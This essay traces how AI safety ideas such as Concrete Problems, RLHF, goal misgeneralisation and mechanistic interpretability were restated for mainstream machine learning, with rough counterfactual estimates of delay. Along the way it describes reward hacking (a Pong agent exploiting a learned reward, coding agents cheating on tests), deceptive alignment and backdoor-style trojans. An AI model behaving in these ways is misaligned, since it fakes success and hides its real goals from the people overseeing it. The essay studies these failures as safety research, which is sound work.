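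Statisticians developed a general theory of distributional shift without a safety community. Engineers can evidently see a common problem behind separate failures when those failures are frequent and expensive enough. Reward hacking became both once companies sold coding agents that could cheat on tests, and it is hard to believe that researchers would have kept treating every case as a separate bug. They might well have started later, though, and studied the damage to the product more than the possibility that a system would learn to hide what it was doing.

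On the opposing view, the safety community as a whole deserves the credit. By June 2016 that community had grants, several institutes and friends in the leading laboratories, so it would have survived without any one paper.

### How long the delay would have been

If *Concrete Problems* had not existed in June 2016, but the same people had been in the same positions, an adequate version could have come from several places. The chances below are guesses, and the delays are rounded.

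| Next adequate version | Delay in years | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agenda, if researchers had accepted it | 0.1 | 10 per cent |
| Another paper by some of the same authors | 0.75 | 40 per cent |
| Something like DeepMind's gridworlds, from people outside the group | 2 | 45 per cent |
| Nothing until language models made the problems obvious | 6 | 5 per cent |

The average is about a year and a half, a fifth of which comes from the least likely row. Six months to two years seems like a reasonable range.

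The second row gets a high chance because the authors were nearly ready. Steinhardt and Christiano had both published essays on the subject, and Amodei told Baum that they had all found they shared "the same general perspective". But MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser had drafted a similar paper and left it unpublished, so readiness doesn't guarantee publication. The third row allows for a date slightly later than 2017, when the gridworlds actually appeared, because the DeepMind researchers had read *Concrete Problems* in draft and might have moved more slowly without it. They also knew the older ideas from other work, since Orseau had worked on the delusion box and with Armstrong.

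Removing the six authors along with the paper would make the second row impossible. If its 40 per cent moved to the third row, the average would rise to about two years. Removing the whole safety community would make the last row much more likely and could add several years, but that figure would also include the influence of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their funders.

The estimate also depends on how much the authors' affiliations mattered. If researchers paid attention mainly because the authors worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, a version by academics or by MIRI might have appeared soon but made little difference. The delay would then be closer to two years than to six months, unless DeepMind had published the replacement.

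The range covers only the three translated problems, and the delay probably differs among them. For scalable oversight, it may have been only a few months, because Christiano was already pursuing the idea. Reward hacking would probably have come up as soon as OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game, though someone would still have had to treat the result as more than a funny bug. Side effects had the fewest people working on them and no commercial demand at the time, so the paper may have saved the most time there. That was also the problem on which researchers later made the least practical progress.

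An early delay doesn't have to last. Most of the growth in safety papers at the main conferences came after 2022, when language models gave many more researchers a reason to work on the subject. If the first experiments on reward hacking had come in 2018 instead of 2016, the field in 2026 might be only a few months behind where it is, or not behind at all. It would be further behind if later researchers relied heavily on the early experiments, but the experiments with vase-avoiding agents seem to have contributed little to research on coding agents that cheat.

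### The authors' later careers

Several people who wrote *Concrete Problems* became far more influential after 2016. Amodei and Olah helped to found Anthropic in 2021, and Christiano led OpenAI's work on training systems from human preferences, a method companies later used to make language models follow instructions. The paper and this later work both grew out of interests they already had, so not all of the later work is a result of the paper. Christiano was already writing about oversight, and Olah was already making neural networks easier to understand. Olah's work contributed much more to the growth of interpretability research than the paper did.

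The paper may have helped their careers in smaller ways. It associated Amodei's name with safety just as he was moving to OpenAI, and it helped him persuade some doubtful colleagues there, which could have made it easier to hire people for the safety team. But crediting the paper with Anthropic's existence requires believing that the company's founders would have lost interest in AI safety if they had not published it in 2016.

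## Three other restatements compared

Christiano's work on human preferences, Olah's on interpretability, and some experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal were also restatements. For each, it matters what existed beforehand, what the restatement added, what people did next, and whether the receiving field already had the idea.

### Learning from human preferences

Christiano began writing in 2015 about training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. He thought the simplest plausible way to make an AI safe was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take highly rated actions. Amodei told Wiblin that Christiano was probably among the people who had done the most to promote clear thinking about AI safety and connect it to current systems.

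Machine learning researchers already had much of this idea. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a system that learns a reward function from a human trainer. Starting in 2011, Riad Akrour and colleagues published work on agents that learn from people's rankings of the agents' behaviour. In 2012 Aaron Wilson and two colleagues proposed learning from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, though in their experiments a computer model made the comparisons instead of people.

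These systems handled only small problems. Akrour's simulated machines had four degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and the reward depended on features the researchers had written by hand. A deep reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of experience, too many for people to watch in full. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many people in AI safety, thought training on such expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in the deeper problems with the approach, which he wanted to study.

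In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried to show that training AI systems on human judgments was practical. Christiano had considered using simulated judgments, but Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that real ones would be more convincing.

Their method runs three processes at once. An agent acts in its environment, and a standard algorithm trains it to earn more of a predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to assign rewards that agree with these choices. It treats the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

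P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, P is about 73 per cent. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which brings this down to 71 per cent. To save effort, they trained several predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most.

Agents trained with 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents that could see the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, agents trained this way matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. People usually took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took them between half an hour and five hours. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated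 one-legged robot to do backflips, which would be hard to describe in a formula.

The human results came from a single run per task, and the researchers themselves judged the backflips and two of the robotics tasks. They also ran into reward hacking. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes exploited a weakness in the predicted reward by learning to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training made such exploits harder.

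Christiano and colleagues mentioned Bostrom and *Concrete Problems* in their introduction, but their paper was just as relevant to someone who only wanted to train a robot to scramble an egg. They acknowledged following Akrour's basic approach and Wilson's way of collecting comparisons. The main contribution they claimed was scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning at a reasonable price. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost about $25. The experiment involved little translation, since machine learning already had the idea in its own vocabulary, but it mattered because it removed a practical objection to using human feedback.

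### What would have happened without that work

Getting the method to work on language models took longer. Christiano tried it with Alec Radford in mid-2017, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then, and in 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and Ryan Lowe eventually led the effort to use the results in products. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists it among the usual stages in training the most advanced AI systems.

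Christiano published his assessment in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the discussion below it, he wrote that somebody was definitely going to use RLHF eventually. His group had done so before it mattered commercially, and others would have done so once it did. He thought John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded and done this or something equally good. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so on this account the 2017 experiment came at least three years before commercial demand would have produced something like it.

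He thought those years were useful because it is hard to work on difficult safety problems before anyone has tried the basic solution. Few people will study why RLHF might fail on future systems if nobody has used it on current ones. But he considered the best argument against his own impact to be that people could have waited for RLHF to arrive anyway and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, hadn't worked well on models of GPT-3's size. He had underestimated how large a model it needed by a factor of about 100.

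Other critics thought the work had done harm by making AI more profitable. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in AI, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, and that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that the commenter called it economically unviable. Another reader thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

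Their final estimates differed less than their arguments did. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that his own years of work on RLHF and language models had brought it forward by a few days.

Christiano and his critics both assume that RLHF would have arrived later without him. He counts its earlier arrival as a benefit, and they count it as a harm. If it would have arrived at the same time anyway, he deserves neither much credit nor much blame. He can consistently claim more benefit than harm, though, because for the first few years safety researchers could learn from the method while hardly anyone could sell it.

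The commenter also objected to using Schulman as evidence that others would have done the work. Schulman was himself motivated partly by safety and had co-written *Concrete Problems*. The only other laboratory known to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. As with *Concrete Problems*, removing one person might have delayed the work only a little, but removing the whole group could have delayed it by years.

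### Agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguished what training selects a system to do from what the system itself is trying to do. The paper called a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does no searching, so it is not an optimiser. A neural network might become an optimiser during training, in which case the paper called it a mesa-optimiser.

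A mesa-optimiser's internal objective may differ from the objective it was trained on. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for red things will earn as much in training as one that looks for doors, but it will go to the wrong objects in a building with blue doors and red furniture. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal.

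"Risks from Learned Optimization" developed ideas that Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed informally in 2016, and MIRI supported the research. The paper described the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood. Testing directly whether a neural network was a mesa-optimiser would have meant finding both the search and its objective inside the network, and the paper included no experiment that did so.

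In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) looked at behaviour instead. Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels and became good at reaching the coin.

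The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. An agent that ignores coins will sometimes hit one by accident, so the researchers calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than this calculation predicted, so it may have learned a little about coins. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent scored only 3.63 per cent above the baseline, and that small advantage could have come just from avoiding monsters and lava.

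The agent might have learned to go to the wall or to move right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out which. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different goal from the part that chooses actions, and neither goal was the coin.

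When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for it much more often. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. But nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this was a mistake only if the designers wanted lines.

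### What the experiments left out

Langosco and colleagues stated that their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Under their definition, an agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in a new environment and

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here τ is the path the agent takes. The left side is how probable that path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, and the right side is how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed responses to what it observes. The researchers tested this on paths they had scripted in a gridworld. For paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999. For paths that mostly wandered, it was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

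This definition doesn't specify how the agent chooses its path. A CoinRun agent could search through possible routes, or it could have learned to press right and jump when something is in the way. Hubinger and colleagues cared about that difference because they expected searching systems to find new and possibly extreme ways of reaching their objectives. The experiments also didn't involve deception, since the CoinRun agent was not hiding anything during training, when moving right and collecting coins had the same result.

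Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, broadened the definition further by no longer requiring reinforcement learning or any internal representation of a goal, though the system still had to remain capable of the intended task. In one example, they showed Gopher, a language model, ten dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The model could do the arithmetic but behaved as if it had to ask at least one question. Calling this a goal is a stretch, since copying the dialogues' pattern would have the same result. A broader definition makes examples easier to find, but each one is weaker evidence for the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues had described.

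Machine learning researchers already knew about closely related failures. Image classifiers often rely on misleading features that happen to work in training, a failure called shortcut learning, and the whole subject is a form of distributional shift. Langosco and colleagues added the distinction between an agent that loses its skills in a new situation and one that keeps them but uses them for the wrong purpose. One of Shah's examples shows why the distinction matters. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always chose the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and built up a large negative score, whereas acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

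Unlike *Concrete Problems*, both papers connected their experiments to the possibility that advanced AI could disempower humanity. ICML, one of the field's main conferences, accepted Langosco's paper in 2022, so by then at least some reviewers were willing to accept a paper that discussed this possibility.

The people involved were again mostly insiders. AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field, had brought Langosco's original team together. Langosco and Koch had each thought of demonstrating the problem, but both knew the same literature, so this isn't independent rediscovery. The maze experiment drew on a 2020 forum post by Hubinger, and an experiment with keys and chests came from a 2019 post by Matthew Barnett. Shah's paper appeared 17 months after Langosco's first version. Without Langosco's team, the field might have waited about that long for similar experiments, or somewhat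 longer if the team's results had helped Shah's work.

### Goal misgeneralisation in 2025 and 2026

Earlier work had shown that the failure happens, and later researchers asked when it happens and how to prevent it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in one corner. Suppose the best possible score in each maze is 1, and the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of a thousand. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops once the average score is within 0.001 of the best possible may never correct the mouse. The paper proves a general version of this result.

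They also proved that a different training objective avoids the problem. An adversary chooses the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. Existing methods only approximate this objective. In experiments they did better than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The proof also assumes that designers can build the unusual mazes and reward the right behaviour in them, which will be harder outside a simulation.

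Brown and Young tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach one object, or first one object and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often, with 90 per cent accuracy on pairs held back for testing. Agents trained in two stages often kept the goal from the first stage after the second, even when the second object had nothing in common with the first. This could matter for language models, which also go through several stages of training, though the evidence comes from mazes.

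Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour, whereas Langosco's agent had preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Which feature an agent learns probably depends on the details of its network and task, so designers can't rely on a simple rule to predict it.

The term "goal misgeneralisation" is now used outside maze experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites Langosco's, Shah's and Abdel Sadek's papers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, discusses goal misgeneralisation together with reward hacking and warns that human feedback may reward answers that only look correct. That problem is closer to reward hacking, because Shah and colleagues used "goal misgeneralisation" for failures that occur even when the feedback is right.

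### The dispute over renaming in interpretability

Interpretability researchers needed a translation less, because many of them were already studying language models when the safety community arrived. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of the two groups. By 2016, language researchers were publishing detailed studies of what neural networks had learned about grammar. They held their first workshop on interpretability in 2018, and their field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

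Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 while working on image classifiers. At the time, most interpretability research on images used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Olah wanted to work out how groups of neurons carried out a computation, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe call this crucial and novel within computer vision.

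Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, and many newcomers followed, often because they worried about existential risk. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the goals and methods of their work on language models directly continued existing research, but they had come from outside the field and often didn't know this. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums that language researchers seldom read. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the new community, wrote a popular guide that traced the common technique of activation patching to a 2022 paper, but other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

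Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, argued in 2023 that safety researchers had renamed or reinvented several lines of work. Safety researchers used "polysemanticity" for neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, and "superposition" for the way a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had been studying "entangled" representations since 2012, and the literature on them had its own survey. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used "polysemous" and "superposition" for representations of words. Casper worried that two groups were working on the same problem without finding each other's papers.

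Casper made a similar point about reconstructing a network's algorithm by hand. This resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit given behaviour, and researchers in that field had learned that methods for small problems rarely scale to large ones. Readers disputed some of the parallels. One agreed that mechanistic researchers might learn from program synthesis but thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Another rejected Casper's claim that detecting deception is nearly the same as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and triggered by a particular cue. This reader argued that deception needn't involve such a cue or a sharp change in behaviour.

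A third reader objected that reframing old ideas is valuable anyway. Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, has made that case with examples from physics. Joseph-Louis Lagrange rewrote Newton's mechanics without adding new physics, yet modern physics relies heavily on his version and on William Rowan Hamilton's. Potential energy began as a mathematical shortcut for calculating gravitational forces. Shimi argues that people don't immediately see everything that follows from what they know, so a new formulation can lead them to consequences they would otherwise miss.

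One commenter pointed out that Lagrange thought the principle of least action, as it stood in his day, was not particularly important, and that Hamilton introduced the modern version in 1834, two decades after Lagrange died. This correction leaves Shimi's main point intact, but it suggests that a reformulation's value may depend on what people later do with it. The new versions made some problems much easier for physicists to solve, which is a better reason to praise them than their being new.

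Lagrange and his readers knew Newton's mechanics, but newcomers to interpretability who had never read the older work could repeat its mistakes. Language researchers had found, for example, that some tests for grammatical knowledge seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer methods are open to many of the same criticisms. Several of Shimi's readers accepted that rediscovery is useful but still wanted authors to point out the earlier versions. One cited Jacob Steinhardt's remark that otherwise people who know the earlier work can't tell whether a post is worth reading.

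The new community did contribute new research. Its best-known early finding on language models was the induction head, a component that works with others to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after ABABA. Earlier researchers had mostly described such components individually, not how they work together. The community also brought attention and money, including millions of dollars in grants from funders connected with effective altruism. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticize much else about it, credit it with the field's new popularity.

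It is unclear how much of the resulting research would have happened anyway. Someone from outside machine learning who was worried about AI would probably not have attended a workshop on computational linguistics. But Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe established researchers adopting the word "mechanistic" because students and funders liked it, and many of those researchers would have done much the same work under the old name.

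### When a restatement earns credit

| | Human preferences | Goal misgeneralisation | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What existed before | Christiano's essays; small experiments with human feedback | An argument about networks that search internally | Several years of research on language models |
| What the restatement added | A demonstration on much harder tasks at low cost | A behavioural definition and repeatable experiments | A new term, some new findings, many new people |
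| What followed | Widespread use in language models | Proofs, training methods and predictions, mostly tested in mazes | Rapid growth, with some duplicated work |
| Whether the receiving field had the idea | Yes, but many doubted it was practical | It knew of similar failures but rarely separated skills from goals | Largely yes for language, much less so for images |

In every case the receiving field already had something close to the idea, so novelty is a poor explanation for why the results differed. A better criterion is whether the restatement let people do work they could not or would not have done before. The preference experiment easily meets it, despite being the least novel, because it removed the objection about cost.

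Langosco's experiments meet the criterion, but for a narrower subject than the one Hubinger and colleagues had raised. Researchers could now measure how often an agent pursued the wrong goal and try to reduce it, but they were no better able to tell whether the agent was searching internally or planning to deceive anyone. Credit for work on wrong goals shouldn't extend to work on internal search or deception just because both come from the same paper.

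Even an elegant restatement deserves credit only if it changes someone's work. In interpretability, Olah gave people who worked on images a different kind of research to do. Language researchers could already do most of what the newcomers proposed, so they benefited mainly from extra colleagues and funding. Shimi's examples from physics also meet this standard, because the new formulations made new calculations practical.

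Showing that people could not do something is usually easier than showing that they would not have done it. Anyone can read the earlier papers on human feedback and see how small the tasks were. But claiming that a student would not have taken up interpretability without the word "mechanistic" requires guessing at the student's motives and alternatives.

The criterion also leaves open whether the work was worth doing. Christiano's critics agreed that RLHF had let people do new things, and some objected to it for that reason.

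A restatement also doesn't need its own vocabulary to meet the criterion. Langosco and colleagues originally called their subject "objective robustness failure". They switched to "goal misgeneralisation" when they learned that Shah's team was using it, partly to avoid having two terms for the same thing in the field.
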